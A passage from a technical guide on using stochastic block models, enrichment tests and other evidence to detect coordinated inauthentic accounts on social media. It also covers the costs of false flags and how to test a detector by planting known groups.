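The number of nats needed to describe the table grows with the square of the number of blocks, so in a large graph it can outweigh the evidence for real but small groups. Peixoto's example has 64 groups of ten nodes, with every pair linked inside each group and no links between groups. The best fit merges the groups in pairs, giving 32 blocks. By his formulas, splitting them correctly would shorten the description of edges and membership by about 1,600 nats, but the table would grow from 528 entries to 2,080 and take about 1,900 more nats to describe.

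Most of those entries are zero, so listing each one is wasteful. *Hierarchical block structures and high-resolution model selection in large networks* (Peixoto, 2013) solved this with the nested SBM. It treats the blocks as the nodes of a smaller graph, with the edge counts as edges, fits another SBM to that graph, and repeats this until one block remains. Each level provides a short description of the table below it. The nested model finds all 64 groups.

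The largest number of blocks that a plain SBM can find grows with the square root of the number of accounts, as it does for modularity. In a nested SBM, it grows almost in proportion to the number of accounts. The plain model is a nested model with one level, so the nested model never needs a longer description and is the sensible default for a social media graph.

The levels also make the result easier to interpret. In graph-tool's guide, the nested model divides a worm's nervous system, with 297 neurons and 2,359 connections, into 16 blocks at the bottom level and 5, 2 and 1 at the levels above. In a graph of political accounts, the upper levels would probably show broad divisions such as party or language, so an analyst looking for an operator's accounts would start at the bottom.

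### Searching for the best division

As with modularity, no known fast algorithm always finds the best division. Peixoto's method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which makes a long series of small random changes and accepts or rejects each one:

1. Pick an account at random, and then one of its neighbours.
2. Find the neighbour's block. Propose a new block for the account, choosing each block in proportion to the number of edges it has with the neighbour's block. Occasionally propose a block at random, which may be a new one.
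3. Calculate the change in description length, Δ. If the description gets shorter, make the move. If it gets longer, make the move anyway with probability e^(−Δ).

Step 3 also adjusts for moves that the algorithm would propose more often in one direction than in the other. After enough iterations, the algorithm visits each division in proportion to its probability under the model.

Step 2 matters for amplifiers because, unlike Louvain, it can move an account into a block where the account has no neighbours. An amplifier's neighbour is usually a target, and the amplifiers' block has the most edges to the targets. If one amplifier in the worked network were in the wrong block and every other account were in the right one, about 45% of the proposals would move that amplifier to the correct block. The proposals don't favour assortative groups over other kinds.

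A search that moves one account at a time can get stuck. If two real groups share a block, moving one account into a new block of its own makes the description longer. The search therefore also tries merging two whole blocks or splitting one. A good starting point helps, so Peixoto begins with many small blocks, merges them step by step, and keeps the number of blocks that gives the shortest description.

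Different runs can still find different partitions. Analysts usually run the search several times, keep the partition with the shortest description, and then refine it with merges and splits that shorten the description further. For the worm's nervous system, this refinement saved another 112 nats after the first search had finished. Under the model, that difference makes the first partition far less probable than the refined one, so an analyst should not trust a single run. Simulated annealing, which often accepts moves that lengthen the description at first and then does so less and less, takes longer but can find an even shorter description.

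### Membership probabilities

Other divisions may describe a network nearly as well as the one with the shortest description. In the karate club network, the best fit is a single block. It is about 74 times as probable as a division into leaders and followers, and 256 times as probable as the division into the two factions that later split the club. But there are so many divisions into more than one block that together they have about half of the total probability. Reporting only the best fit would suggest that the club had no groups.

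An analyst can instead let the MCMC run and collect the divisions it passes through. graph-tool's example makes 100,000 passes over a network of characters from *Les Misérables* and saves the division after every tenth pass. Block numbers are arbitrary, so block 3 in one division may be block 7 in the next, and the software has to match up the blocks before counting. An account's membership probability for a block is the share of saved divisions that place it there.

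These probabilities are useful when a decision concerns individual accounts. An account in the amplifier block in 98% of the divisions is a much safer candidate for investigation than one there in 55%, although the best fit may put both in that block. The figure is conditional on the graph and the model, and it is the probability that the account has the same pattern of links as the rest of the block. A genuine account, such as that of a journalist's most devoted reader, could therefore also score 98%.

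Peixoto recommends sampling divisions for prediction and when there is enough computing time, and using the single best division for a summary. Individual samples contain more random detail than the best division, so only their average is informative.

### Direction, weights, layers and two-sided graphs

Analysts can adapt the model to the kind of graph they have built. The choice affects what counts as evidence.

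In a directed SBM, the rows of the block matrix are senders and the columns are receivers, so the matrix shows who approaches whom. This is useful for analyzing replies, but it can greatly reduce the gain from separating amplifiers from targets. Suppose again that nobody replies to the amplifiers and that all edges between targets and ordinary accounts point towards the targets. Separating amplifiers from targets then improves the directed score by only about 9 nats, compared with 661 without direction. The gain is small because the degree-corrected model takes as given how many replies each account sent and received, so it already accounts for the amplifiers receiving none.

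The evidence for separate blocks is now in the number of nats needed to state those numbers. If all ways of sharing out the replies are equally likely, stating them takes about 844 nats for the merged block and 488 for the separate ones. That saving of about 356 nats is more than the extra block adds to the description length. An analyst working with directed edges should therefore compare full description lengths and ignore the short score.

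**Weights.** If one account replied to another 30 times, the analyst can record one edge, 30 edges, or one edge with a weight of 30. Recording 30 edges uses all the data but treats each reply as independent evidence, so one long argument could affect how accounts are grouped. Recording one unweighted edge avoids this but loses the difference between a single reply and daily replies. A weighted SBM models the existence of an edge and its weight separately. It also suits similarity scores in a co-action graph, since they are not whole numbers. graph-tool's *graph_tool.inference* module includes a weighted SBM.

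Reposts, replies and mentions can each have their own layer, with the same accounts in every layer. Pamfil, Howison and colleagues (2018), in *Relating modularity maximization and stochastic block models in multilayer networks*, note that many layered SBMs require the same blocks in every layer. Some of these let each layer have its own block matrix, so one block could be assortative for reposts and non-assortative for replies. That would suit a campaign like the simulated one in which agents sent most of their reposts to teammates but more than half of their comments to outsiders.

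Each layer adds another table to the description, so separate layers are worthwhile only if the patterns really differ. Pamfil and colleagues developed an alternative that lets groups change from layer to layer, but its planted partition model is suited to finding assortative groups.

**Two-sided graphs.** An analyst can fit an SBM directly to the two-sided graph of accounts and the items they acted on, as long as no block mixes the two. The fit gives account blocks, item blocks, and the rate at which each account block uses each item block. This is preferable to fitting a co-action graph, where a popular post adds an edge for every pair of its reposters and the SBM treats those edges as independent evidence although they stem from one post. The two-sided graph is also smaller, so it takes far less time to fit. When the items are the accounts that received replies, an account that both sends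 and receives appears once on each side, so its two roles can fall into different blocks.

An overlapping SBM lets an account belong to several blocks, so it can represent a commercial service whose accounts work for several clients. An ordinary SBM can represent the same service by putting accounts that serve the same two clients in their own block, and this description is usually shorter. Peixoto reports that overlapping models give longer descriptions than ordinary ones for most real networks, especially large ones.

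### Comparing with the planted partition model

A general SBM is a poor choice if every group in the graph is assortative, because it encodes unnecessary detail about the rates between blocks. An analyst can check whether this is the case by fitting Zhang and Peixoto's Bayesian version of the planted partition model to the same graph and comparing description lengths. The uniform variant has one rate within groups and one between them, while the non-uniform variant gives each group its own internal rate.

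Zhang and Peixoto compared the two variants with the degree-corrected SBM, in plain and nested form, on 29 real networks. The general SBM had the shortest description for most of them. Three of their examples show the range:

| Network | Planted partition (nats) | Nested SBM (nats) | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| American football games | 1,761.5 (uniform) | 1,780.6 | Planted partition |
| Political books bought together | 1,337.7 (non-uniform) | 1,343.4 | Planted partition |
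| High school friendships | 8,944.1 (non-uniform) | 8,775.8 | Nested SBM |

The football result corresponds to odds of nearly 200 million to 1, and the result for the books to about 300 to 1. For a network of dolphins and a network of associations between terrorists, the odds did not clearly favor either kind of model.

In the high school network, the SBM outperformed the planted partition model by 168 nats, even though every block it found was assortative. Its blocks were mostly subdivisions of the planted partition model's groups, distinguished by which other groups their members befriended. So a general model can help even when an analyst expects only rings, because it can distinguish two rings that promote different outsiders. In other networks, including the political blogs, the best-fitting SBM had a much lower Q than the planted partition fit, which suggests that assortative groups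 were not the main pattern.

The planted partition model did much better than modularity maximisation at rejecting chance patterns. In a protein interaction network, modularity maximisation found 185 communities, and it found 168 after the researchers shuffled the edges. The planted partition model found two communities in the real network and one in the shuffled version.

On the worked network, the non-uniform variant misses less than Q does. It can set the amplifiers' internal rate to zero, and its description is about 340 nats shorter when the amplifiers and targets are separate groups than when they are merged. But it predicts 650 edges between every pair of groups, when the actual numbers are 1,000, 200 and 750. For the same three groups, the general SBM's description is about 286 nats shorter than the variant's, and only the general SBM represents the amplifiers' concentration on the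 targets.

The comparison applies to the whole graph, so if a graph has hundreds of ordinary communities and one small set of amplifiers, the planted partition model could score better because of the communities. An analyst should therefore look through the SBM's blocks whichever model scores better.

### Software and running costs

The main software for fitting these models is graph-tool, a free and open-source Python library with a C++ core, which Peixoto maintains. Version 4.0 is current as of December 2026. Graph-tool includes the plain, nested, weighted, overlapping and planted partition models, and it reports description lengths in nats, so models of the same data can be compared directly.

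The default settings are mostly sensible. The fit corrects for degrees unless the analyst turns this off, and the code for the planted partition model uses a more refined description of degrees than the equal-chances rule in the calculations above. This description first records how many accounts in each block have each degree, and Peixoto found that it shortened the description of the political blogs further. It also restores some of the information that degree correction removes, because a block of accounts with nearly identical degrees takes less information to describe.

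According to graph-tool's documentation, the running time of *minimize_nested_blockmodel_dl*, which fits the nested model, grows as E ln² V, where E is the number of edges and V the number of nodes. Fitting a million accounts instead of 100,000, with ten times as many edges, therefore takes about 14 times as long. The time needed to move one account between blocks depends on how many edges the account has, not on the number of blocks. Sampling to estimate membership probabilities takes additional time, often much more than the first fit, because every pass visits all the edges again.

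Peixoto reported in 2017 that the method had worked on graphs of 10 million to 100 million edges. The filtered mention graph from the British election has 1.3 million edges, well below that size, but the unfiltered graph has 1.15 billion, more than ten times the largest size he reported. For data of that size, fitting the two-sided graph is more practical than raising the filter threshold until the co-action graph is small enough to fit, which would remove many of the less active accounts.

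## Deciding which blocks to flag

A fitted block model sorts every account into a block but doesn't show which blocks are suspicious. A bot network can form a block, but so can a singer's fans or the regular readers of a newspaper. The analyst has to decide which blocks to investigate, and then find evidence from outside the graph.

### Reading the block matrix

Raw edge counts are a poor guide, because large, active blocks have many edges to almost everyone. Dividing each count by the number of edges expected by chance corrects for this. In the network with 100 amplifiers, this ratio was 9.0 between amplifiers and targets and 0 among the amplifiers. *Dual-Corrected Stochastic Block Model (DC²SBM)* (2026) notes that one matrix can describe a mixture of assortative and disassortative groups. Reading the matrix one row at a time therefore helps, since each row describes how one block relates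 to all the others.

| Pattern | Links inside the block | Links to other blocks | Suspicious example | Innocent examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual amplification | Far above chance | Near or below chance | A reposting ring | Fan clubs, members of a parliament |
| Outward linking | At or below chance | Far above chance with one or two blocks | Accounts crowding journalists' threads | A newspaper's readers, an airline's unhappy customers |
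| Seeders with amplifiers | High in a small block, low in a larger one | The larger block links mostly to the small one | A fake news site and the accounts that repost it | A charity and its volunteers |

Among blocks with the same pattern, those with the most concentrated edges deserve attention first. The amplifiers in the worked network had 83% of their edges with only 20 accounts. The share of the targets' edges that come from the block is also useful. The 100 amplifiers accounted for 57% of the targets' edges to other blocks, whereas 100 devoted readers would be a tiny part of a national newspaper's audience.

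A model with 2,000 blocks has 4 million cells if the edges have directions, too many to read by eye. The analyst can rank the cells by how much each one adds to the model's score. A cell adds its number of edges multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio between that number and the number expected by chance. This ranking favours large blocks, so a small ring could be far down the list. A second ranking by the ratio alone, limited to cells with at least a few dozen edges, would put such a ring at the top.

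### Innocent groups with the same patterns

Fans are the clearest example of innocent mutual amplification. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024) describes fans on X, Instagram and Weibo who post the same hashtag in large numbers to make it more visible, and like their idols' posts to show how popular the idols are. Core fans work out how the platforms rank posts and write tutorials for other fans.

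Other open or commercial groups behave in similar ways. *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook* (2025) applied the usual detection techniques to Facebook and found some influence operations, but it mostly found media groups sharing news stories, activists sharing memes, advertisers promoting gambling and scams, and large public groups hijacked to spread advertisements. Some of these are harmful, but an analyst who labelled them all as foreign propaganda would usually be wrong.

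Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, tested how often a detector confuses such groups with real campaigns. They compared ten campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states with members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academic security researchers and a random set of users. They trained a classifier to distinguish the campaigns from the other groups by the size and connectedness of their daily and weekly co-action and repost graphs. On campaigns included in its training, up to 98% of its alarms were correct.

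The program was tested with weekly graphs on campaigns and communities it had not seen before. When a quarter of the groups were campaigns, 60% of its alarms were correct, compared with 28% when a tenth were. The program also had fewer campaigns to learn from in the second case, so the lower share of campaigns explains only part of the drop.

Several false alarms fell on days when politicians were reacting to the same event. Members of Congress looked like a campaign around the 2019 State of the Union address and again when the president declared a national emergency, as did members of Parliament on Remembrance Sunday. An analyst who finds a dense block should therefore check what was in the news at the time.

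Outward linking is harder to interpret because replying to well-known people is common. Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, found that reply attacks on Twitter mostly targeted journalists, news media, officials and politicians, who also receive many genuine replies. They suggest monitoring the targets as an early warning. In a block matrix, that means starting with the columns of frequently attacked accounts and looking for unusual blocks that engage them.

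The graph of a coordinated campaign might contain little data on each account, as a case in Moldova shows. *Cross-platform campaign sows anti-Europe division in Moldova* (2025), from DFRLab, a research lab at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, identified 4,484 accounts that posted 15,284 comments on 132 pages, mainly those of news organisations and government institutions. That is about three comments per account, which is common among real readers. The investigators noticed the network because the accounts posted identical comments, which AI agents could easily reword.

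### A block model of 16 million accounts

Researchers have seldom fitted SBMs to data on coordinated accounts. Most of the single-layer studies that Mannocci and colleagues surveyed group accounts with Louvain or Leiden, and none of the methods they list for graphs with several kinds of action is a block model. A study from 2024 is an exception, though its data come from 2020 and it does not address AI-operated accounts. Kurisaki and Mizuno (2024), in *Analyzing Information Dynamics on X (Twitter) during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, built their graph as follows:

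1. They monitored 500 US and Chinese embassy accounts and about 1.3 million company accounts, and listed the users who quoted or mentioned them. They collected the reposts, mentions and quotes of all the listed users who had engaged with embassies and a tenth of those who had engaged with companies.
2. In this data they looked for accounts that Twitter had suspended for political manipulation. Twitter had published 87,134 such accounts but disguised the names of those with fewer than 5,000 followers. Of the 4,519 that remained identifiable, 105 appeared in the data.
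3. They added the 88,269 accounts that had reposted or mentioned any of the 105, and then 16,148,061 accounts that had reposted or mentioned any of those.

Kurisaki and Mizuno fitted a nested SBM to a graph of 16,236,435 accounts and about 264 million edges, representing 1.6 billion reposts and mentions. The model had 13 layers, including the bottom one, where each account is its own block. The next layer had 1,898 blocks, and the number fell steadily to a single block at the top.

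For each layer, they tested whether any block had a higher share of the 105 known accounts than the rest of the graph. In layers 3 to 7, one block stood out, with 29 of the 105. They chose layer 7 because it had the fewest blocks while still keeping these 29 accounts in a block of their own.

The published counts show what happens to this group of accounts from layer to layer. Because the model is nested, each block in this table contains the one in the row above:

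| Layer | Blocks in the layer | Accounts in the block | Known suspended accounts | Share of the block | Compared with the whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,898 | 108 | 12 | 11% | 17,000 times |
| 2 | 693 | 9,869 | 21 | 0.2% | 330 times |
| 3 | 330 | 30,148 | 29 | 0.1% | 150 times |
| 7 | 26 | 75,336 | 29 | 0.04% | 60 times |
| 8 | 14 | 3,320,135 | 41 | 0.001% | 2 times |

The block of 75,336 accounts also had the most internal activity of any block in layer 7, with about 120 million reposts and mentions, or roughly 1,600 per account. Kurisaki and Mizuno concluded that it probably consists of organised campaigners who repost and mention one another. Another block of 3,244,799 accounts had no internal interactions and interacted mostly with the first. They interpreted it as people susceptible to the campaigners.

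### Why 60 times the base rate can still be very little

The base rate is the share of coordinated accounts among all the accounts examined. In the Tokyo data, known suspended accounts make up 105 of 16.2 million, or about one in 155,000. In a block of 75,336 accounts with 60 times that share, only about one account in 2,600 is known, so suspending the whole block would affect about 2,600 other accounts for each known one.

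The true share is probably higher than 0.04%, because Kurisaki and Mizuno could identify only about 5% of the accounts on Twitter's list, and Twitter is unlikely to have found every account in every operation. The identifiable accounts are clearly not typical of the list, so the count can't simply be scaled up. Doing so would give the block about 560 suspended accounts, or 0.7% of its members, but it would also put more than 200 suspended accounts in the block of 108.

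Between layers 3 and 7, the block gains about 45,000 accounts but no known ones. The block of 108 accounts in layer 1 is a much better place to start an investigation, because one in nine of its members is already on Twitter's list. At five minutes per account, one analyst could review it in nine hours, while the block of 75,336 would take about three years of full-time work.

### Testing a block for known accounts

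An enrichment test measures how surprising it is to find many known accounts in one block. Suppose a graph has N accounts, K of them known, and a block has n accounts, x of them known. If the known accounts were scattered at random, the probability that the block would contain x or more is

p = Σ C(n, j) × C(N − n, K − j) / C(N, K), summed over every j from x upwards,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j accounts from n. By chance, the block of 75,336 would contain about half a known account on average. It contains 29, which gives a p-value of around 10⁻⁴². The block of 108, with 12 known accounts, gives around 10⁻⁴⁷. Neither is a matter of luck.

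Whether to flag a block with a less extreme result depends on how many blocks the analyst tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about one test in 20 gives a false alarm when there is no real effect, so testing the 1,898 blocks in layer 1 could produce about 95. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/1,898, or about 0.00003. With 105 known accounts in the Tokyo graph, a block containing one known account would pass only if it had four members or fewer, while a block containing two could have up to about 1,100.

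Kurisaki and Mizuno did not correct for the number of tests, which matters for one of their other blocks. That block had 648,149 accounts, 11 of them known, and about four known accounts would be expected by chance. They reported a p-value of 0.00083, using an approximation that works poorly when the expected number is small. The exact formula gives about 0.0032. With 26 blocks in the layer, the corrected threshold is 0.0019, so the block passes with the approximate value and fails with the exact one. It fails by a much wider margin if the correction covers all 3,268 blocks in the eight layers.

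The results are harder to trust if the analyst looks at the known accounts before choosing a layer, because the analyst then picks whichever layer makes those accounts stand out. The analyst should choose the layer first, for instance based on how many accounts reviewers can check, or choose it using half of the known accounts and test it with the other half.

Random scattering, which the formula assumes, is also too weak a baseline. All 105 known accounts had at least 5,000 followers when Twitter suspended them, and popular accounts may end up in the same blocks for reasons unrelated to manipulation. A fairer test would repeatedly draw 105 ordinary accounts with similar follower counts, activity and languages, and record how often they cluster as strongly. Kurisaki and Mizuno list language as a topic for future work, so their block of 75,336 could be a language community in which an operation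 was active.

Comparison accounts can overturn an apparently convincing result. An earlier claim that 13 states coordinate their propaganda relied on how often accounts from different states' operations interacted, which amounts to reading the off-diagonal cells of a block matrix. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) overturned the claim by comparing these accounts with ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time.

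Accounts from the Egyptian and Emirati operations engaged with Qatar's accounts no more than expected by chance when compared with ordinary users (p = 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies), although the groups had seemed closely linked. The team corrected for the 197 tests it ran, but the comparison with ordinary users had already shown no significant link. The lowest p-value it lists for any pair of states is 0.39. The tests compared whole groups, so they could have missed cooperation among a few accounts.

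### Where the empty blocks come from

The Tokyo study's other main finding, the block of 3.2 million accounts with no internal interactions, may result from how Kurisaki and Mizuno collected the data. More than 99% of the accounts entered the graph in the last step because they had reposted or mentioned an account added earlier. The researchers collected activity only for users who had engaged with embassies or companies. Any interactions between two accounts outside that group would therefore be missing from the data.

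The rest of the block matrix supports this explanation. The largest block has only five internal interactions among 11.2 million accounts, which Kurisaki and Mizuno describe as ordinary individuals. Together, the two blocks make up 89% of the graph. It is much more likely that the researchers did not collect most of the largest block's activity than that 11 million people reposted or mentioned one another only five times in half a year.

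The two blocks also had no interactions with each other. Kurisaki and Mizuno took this to mean that people susceptible to biased information are isolated from the majority, but missing data would also produce a count of zero.

The collection method may also have affected the block with 29 known accounts. The researchers built the graph outwards from the known accounts, which are therefore at its centre. About one in 840 of the 88,374 accounts from the first two rounds is a known account, compared with one in 2,600 in the block. If most of the block's members came from those rounds, its share of known accounts would be lower than average for that part of the graph. The study does not report where the members came from. This is much less of a concern for the block of 108, because its share is still about 90 times as high as in the first two rounds.

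### Evidence from outside the graph

When a campaign is new, there may be no known accounts to test for. The analyst then needs other traces that accounts under common control might share, drawn from data the model did not use. If the model grouped accounts by whom they reply to, then replies to the same people are not additional evidence.

Timing is one such trace. In the study by Vargas and colleagues, large weekly repost graphs suggested an innocent community, since people who work together repost each other anyway. Graphs linking accounts that posted the same text or link within a minute of each other suggested a campaign. Random delays would defeat this check, as they defeat short time windows.

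Creation dates can reveal accounts that someone set up in bulk. The survey by Mannocci and colleagues describes a method that looks for spikes in the number of accounts created each day, relative to the average for a reference period. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (2026) found that a group of accounts that reposted the same posts was significantly younger than other accounts, although both groups had similar numbers of followers. But crises also lead many ordinary people to create accounts, and operators can avoid a spike by buying old accounts, as IntelEye says it did.

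Shared software may also indicate coordination. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* linked accounts that posted through exactly the same mix of apps. In some of the resulting groups, more than 90% of the posts were reposts. The study also found two sets of accounts that pushed the same narratives but shared no members, which suggests that the operator split them on purpose. A block model could also put such sets in different blocks, so an analyst should compare suspicious blocks with each other before treating them as separate campaigns.

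Shared narratives are the weakest evidence when used alone, because people with the same opinions talk about the same things. Axelrod (2025), in *Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections*, treats separating coordinated accounts from like-minded ones as an open question. He also notes the criticism that very strict similarity thresholds let coordinated accounts pass as ordinary ones. In the science communication study, 96% of the coordinated accounts held contrarian views, compared with 29% of the others. Either an operation or a close-knit community of sceptics could produce that gap.

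High bot scores are also a poor substitute for this evidence. Mannocci and colleagues point out that some automated accounts disclose that they are automated, and that people run many deceptive accounts.

### Combining weak signs

Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024), in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, built a detector that combines account traits with narratives. Like an SBM, it assumes that each account belongs to a hidden group and estimates the groups from the data. However, it uses no links between accounts. It relies on five warning signs, or flags:

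- an unverified profile without a description
- an unverified profile with fewer than 100 posts
- text that several accounts have posted more than ten times in total
- posting through an unusual app
- posting more than 100 times a day on average

The method treats each hashtag as a narrative and selects the 40 whose users have unusually many flags, giving less weight to hashtags with few users. It then sorts the accounts into four groups. The model assumes that one group is much larger than the others and behaves like the average user, and that the three small groups may be coordinated. Since the groups varied from run to run, the researchers fitted the model 20 or 40 times and averaged each account's probability of belonging to a small group.

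They tested it on Twitter data from 2016 to 2021 into which they had mixed posts from five operations that Twitter had exposed. The scores below measure how well the detector ranks the operations' accounts above the others, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking scores the base rate:

| Topic | Ordinary accounts | Operation accounts | Base rate | Flags only | Hashtags only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
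| Xinjiang | 450,000 | About 1,300 | 0.0030 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Hong Kong | 970,000 | About 2,100 | 0.0021 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| US presidential debates | 110,000 | 59 | 0.00053 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Black Lives Matter | 69,800 | 121 | 0.0017 | 0.0055 | 0.083 | 0.13 |

Combining both kinds of evidence gave scores between 76 and 580 times the base rate, and in every case did better than either kind alone. Replacing the suspicious hashtags with the most frequent ones reduced the Xinjiang score from 0.90 to 0.015, so choosing the right narratives is essential. When Smith and colleagues gave the model the correct groups during fitting, it scored 0.96 on Xinjiang but only 0.49 on the debates and on Black Lives Matter. Even then, these signs could not fully separate the smaller operations. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2025), the version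 published in *EPJ Data Science*, reports that the method also did much better than two existing detectors that need no labelled examples.

The Xinjiang data help explain why combining signs works. About 0.3% of the accounts belonged to an operation. In the larger of the two operations, 98% of the accounts had no profile description, compared with 21% of ordinary accounts. By Bayes' rule, an account without a description has about a 1.4% chance of belonging to the operation. If it also used the hashtag #xinjiang, as 93% of the operation's accounts and 12% of the others did, the chance rises to about 10%.

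The hashtag #unhumanrightscouncil was much rarer, used by 6% of the operation's accounts and 0.003% of ordinary accounts. An account with this hashtag and no description has about a 97% chance of belonging to the operation, but flagging only these accounts would miss 94% of the operation. These calculations assume that the traits are independent within each group of accounts. If accounts that lack descriptions also tend to use the same hashtags for some other reason, the combined evidence is weaker than calculated.

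The results may not carry over to AI-operated accounts. An agent can easily fill in a profile description and vary its wording, which would avoid two of the five flags. The approach does not depend on these particular flags, so an analyst could replace them with creation dates or add membership in a suspicious SBM block, though Smith and colleagues tested neither option. They also counted every account outside Twitter's published operations as innocent, so some apparent false alarms may belong to operations that Twitter missed.

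### What a flag should trigger

A flag on a block should start an investigation of its accounts, with no automatic penalty for any of them. Mannocci and colleagues note that network methods need people to interpret the results, which makes them less suitable for automatic decisions. Vargas and colleagues likewise intended their results as evidence for analysts who are considering a takedown. A reasonable review proceeds as follows:

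1. Check whether the way the data were collected could have produced the pattern.
2. Draw a random sample of accounts from the block and a second sample of similar accounts from elsewhere. Mix the two and have reviewers judge the accounts without knowing which sample each came from. If they find as many suspicious accounts in both, the block is probably innocent.
3. Look for shared timing, creation dates, apps and text, and compare the results with the second sample.
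4. Decide about accounts one by one, starting with those that have the highest membership probabilities.
5. Before imposing a lasting penalty, tell the account holders what the accusation is and let them respond.

Examining flagged groups by hand is only practical if they contain few accounts. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) narrowed 49,333 accounts with some similarity to others to 11 groups with 542 members, and the researchers examined each group by hand. They named each group after the accounts its members reposted most or the texts its members copied. Unlike a block number, such a name gives readers something specific to dispute.

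The review may not establish who runs the accounts. Researchers at the Weizenbaum Institute suggest that a large campaign with elaborate content and a sophisticated disguise usually points to an operator with more resources. AI reduces the cost of all three, so this clue is probably less reliable now. Platforms can check login records and payment details. Outside researchers usually cannot, but they can pass their findings to the platform without publishing the names of accounts they are unsure about.

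### What a false flag costs

A person whose account is wrongly suspended loses contacts, an audience and sometimes income, often without learning what the evidence was. The loss is greater when a whole block is wrongly suspended, because the people in it may depend on one another. Suspending a block of activists during a protest could remove their main means of organising.

When accounts link outward, their targets have unusual cells too, so flagging every block with unusual cells would flag the harassed journalists along with their harassers. Checking the direction of the replies and reading them helps to avoid this.

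Asking account holders to prove their identity can also do harm. Mannocci and colleagues mention dissidents among the people who misrepresent who they are online without using automation. For a dissident, losing the account may be less dangerous than handing over a passport to keep it. To rule out one operator running many accounts, a platform could first use checks that don't require a name, such as whether the accounts share devices or log in from the same place.

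## Testing the detector and finding the smallest group it can see

Before anyone suspends an account because of the block it belongs to, the analyst should know how often the detector misses coordinated groups and how often it flags innocent ones. The analyst can't calculate these error rates from the fitted model alone, because nobody knows the true groups in a real graph. The detector has to be tested on groups that are already known because they were planted by hand, exposed by a platform, or created in a simulated campaign.

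### Planting groups in real data

Planting should come first, because it is cheap and uses the graph that the analyst actually has. It works as follows:

1. Choose a pattern and a size, such as 20 amplifiers that each reply to ten of the same 20 popular accounts.
2. Add the invented replies to the platform's records before building the graph, so that the planted accounts go through the same time windows and activity minimums as everyone else.
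3. Build the graph, run modularity maximisation and fit the SBM.
4. For each method, find the group that contains the most planted accounts. Record its recall, the share of the planted accounts that it contains, and its precision, the share of its members that are planted.
5. Repeat with new random edges, then with other sizes, patterns and levels of activity.

Recall is misleading without precision. In the network with 100 amplifiers, modularity maximisation puts every amplifier in one community, so recall is 100%, but that community also contains the 20 targets. With only ten amplifiers, recall is still 100% and precision falls to 33%, because two out of three accounts in the community are targets.

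The analyst needs a fair number of runs, because a method that finds the group in all 20 could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%. A method that fails that often has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 20 runs. A workable definition of the smallest detectable group is the smallest size at which recall and precision both exceed a level chosen in advance, such as 80%, in at least 90% of runs.

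The analyst should also plant decoys, accounts with as many edges as the planted amplifiers but with partners drawn at random. If the SBM regularly puts the decoys in a block together, it is grouping them by something other than shared targets, most likely their level of activity.

Planted groups generated from a block model give the SBM an advantage, because their edges are independent in the way the model assumes. Copying the activity of real accounts and redirecting some of their replies to the chosen targets is more realistic, because it keeps the bursts and uneven habits of real people. Planting measures misses much better than false alarms, because nobody knows whether the other blocks in the graph contain coordinated accounts. If the planted accounts end up in a block with real accounts that reply to the same targets, the analyst should look at those real accounts before counting the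 run as a failure, because they may belong to a real operation.

### Ten amplifiers instead of a hundred

The description length gives a rough idea of what to expect from such a test. Suppose the worked network has ten amplifiers in place of 100. Each still has ten edges to targets and two to ordinary accounts, and the total is still 10,000 edges:

| | Amplifiers | Targets | Ordinary | Total degree |
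|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amplifiers** | 0 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| **Targets** | 100 | 50 | 750 | 950 |
| **Ordinary** | 20 | 750 | 9,080 | 18,930 |

There are 100 edges between amplifiers and targets, where chance would produce about six. The score of the degree-corrected SBM is about 278 nats with three blocks and 160 with the amplifiers and targets merged, so separating them raises the score by about 118. Describing the extra block takes about 45 nats: 17 to identify which ten of the 30 accounts are the amplifiers, and 28 to specify the three additional edge counts. Separating the two groups therefore shortens the description by about 73 nats. This estimate omits smaller terms that change the result by roughly ten nats.

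The same calculation for even smaller groups shows where the advantage disappears:

| Amplifiers | Gain from separating them (nats) | Price of the extra block (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 661 | 80 |
| 10 | 118 | 45 |
| 5 | 67 | 39 |
| 3 | 43 | 35 |
| 2 | 30 | 33 |

The gain vanishes at two or three accounts, because encoding the edge counts takes 28 nats however small the group is. Modularity maximisation merges amplifiers and targets at every size in the table. With ten amplifiers, merging them with the targets raises Q by about 0.009.

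Three accounts is an optimistic limit because this network has only three blocks. The gain from giving the amplifiers their own block depends on their edges and those of their targets, and would still be 118 nats if the ordinary accounts had a million more edges among themselves. But the penalty for an extra block grows with the number of blocks. In a plain SBM with 100 blocks and 1.3 million edges, as many as in the filtered British mention graph, one more block adds 101 edge counts. By Peixoto's formula, the penalty for these is about 560 nats, so it would take roughly 90 amplifiers to justify a block of their own.

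A nested SBM avoids much of this penalty. The size of the reduction depends on the rest of the graph, so the analyst has to find the smallest detectable group size by planting groups of different sizes.

### A limit that no algorithm can beat

Some groups affect the network's edges too little for any method to detect them. *Phase transition in the detection of modules in sparse networks* (2011) used methods from the physics of disordered materials to show that detection changes abruptly from impossible to possible as the contrast between groups grows.

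The simplest case has N accounts in two equal groups. Two accounts have an edge with probability c_in/N if they share a group and c_out/N if they do not, so the average degree c is (c_in + c_out)/2. In a very large graph, detection is possible only if

|c_in − c_out| > 2√c.

The square root reflects chance variation. An account with an expected degree of ten will often have seven or 13 edges, and the difference between the groups has to stand out against that variation. When c is 10, the gap must exceed 6.3. Since c_in and c_out add up to 20, an assortative group needs c_in above about 13.2, which means that at least 66% of its members' edges stay inside it. Other average degrees give other limits:

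| Average degree | Gap needed | Assortative: share of edges inside the group | Disassortative: share of edges inside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
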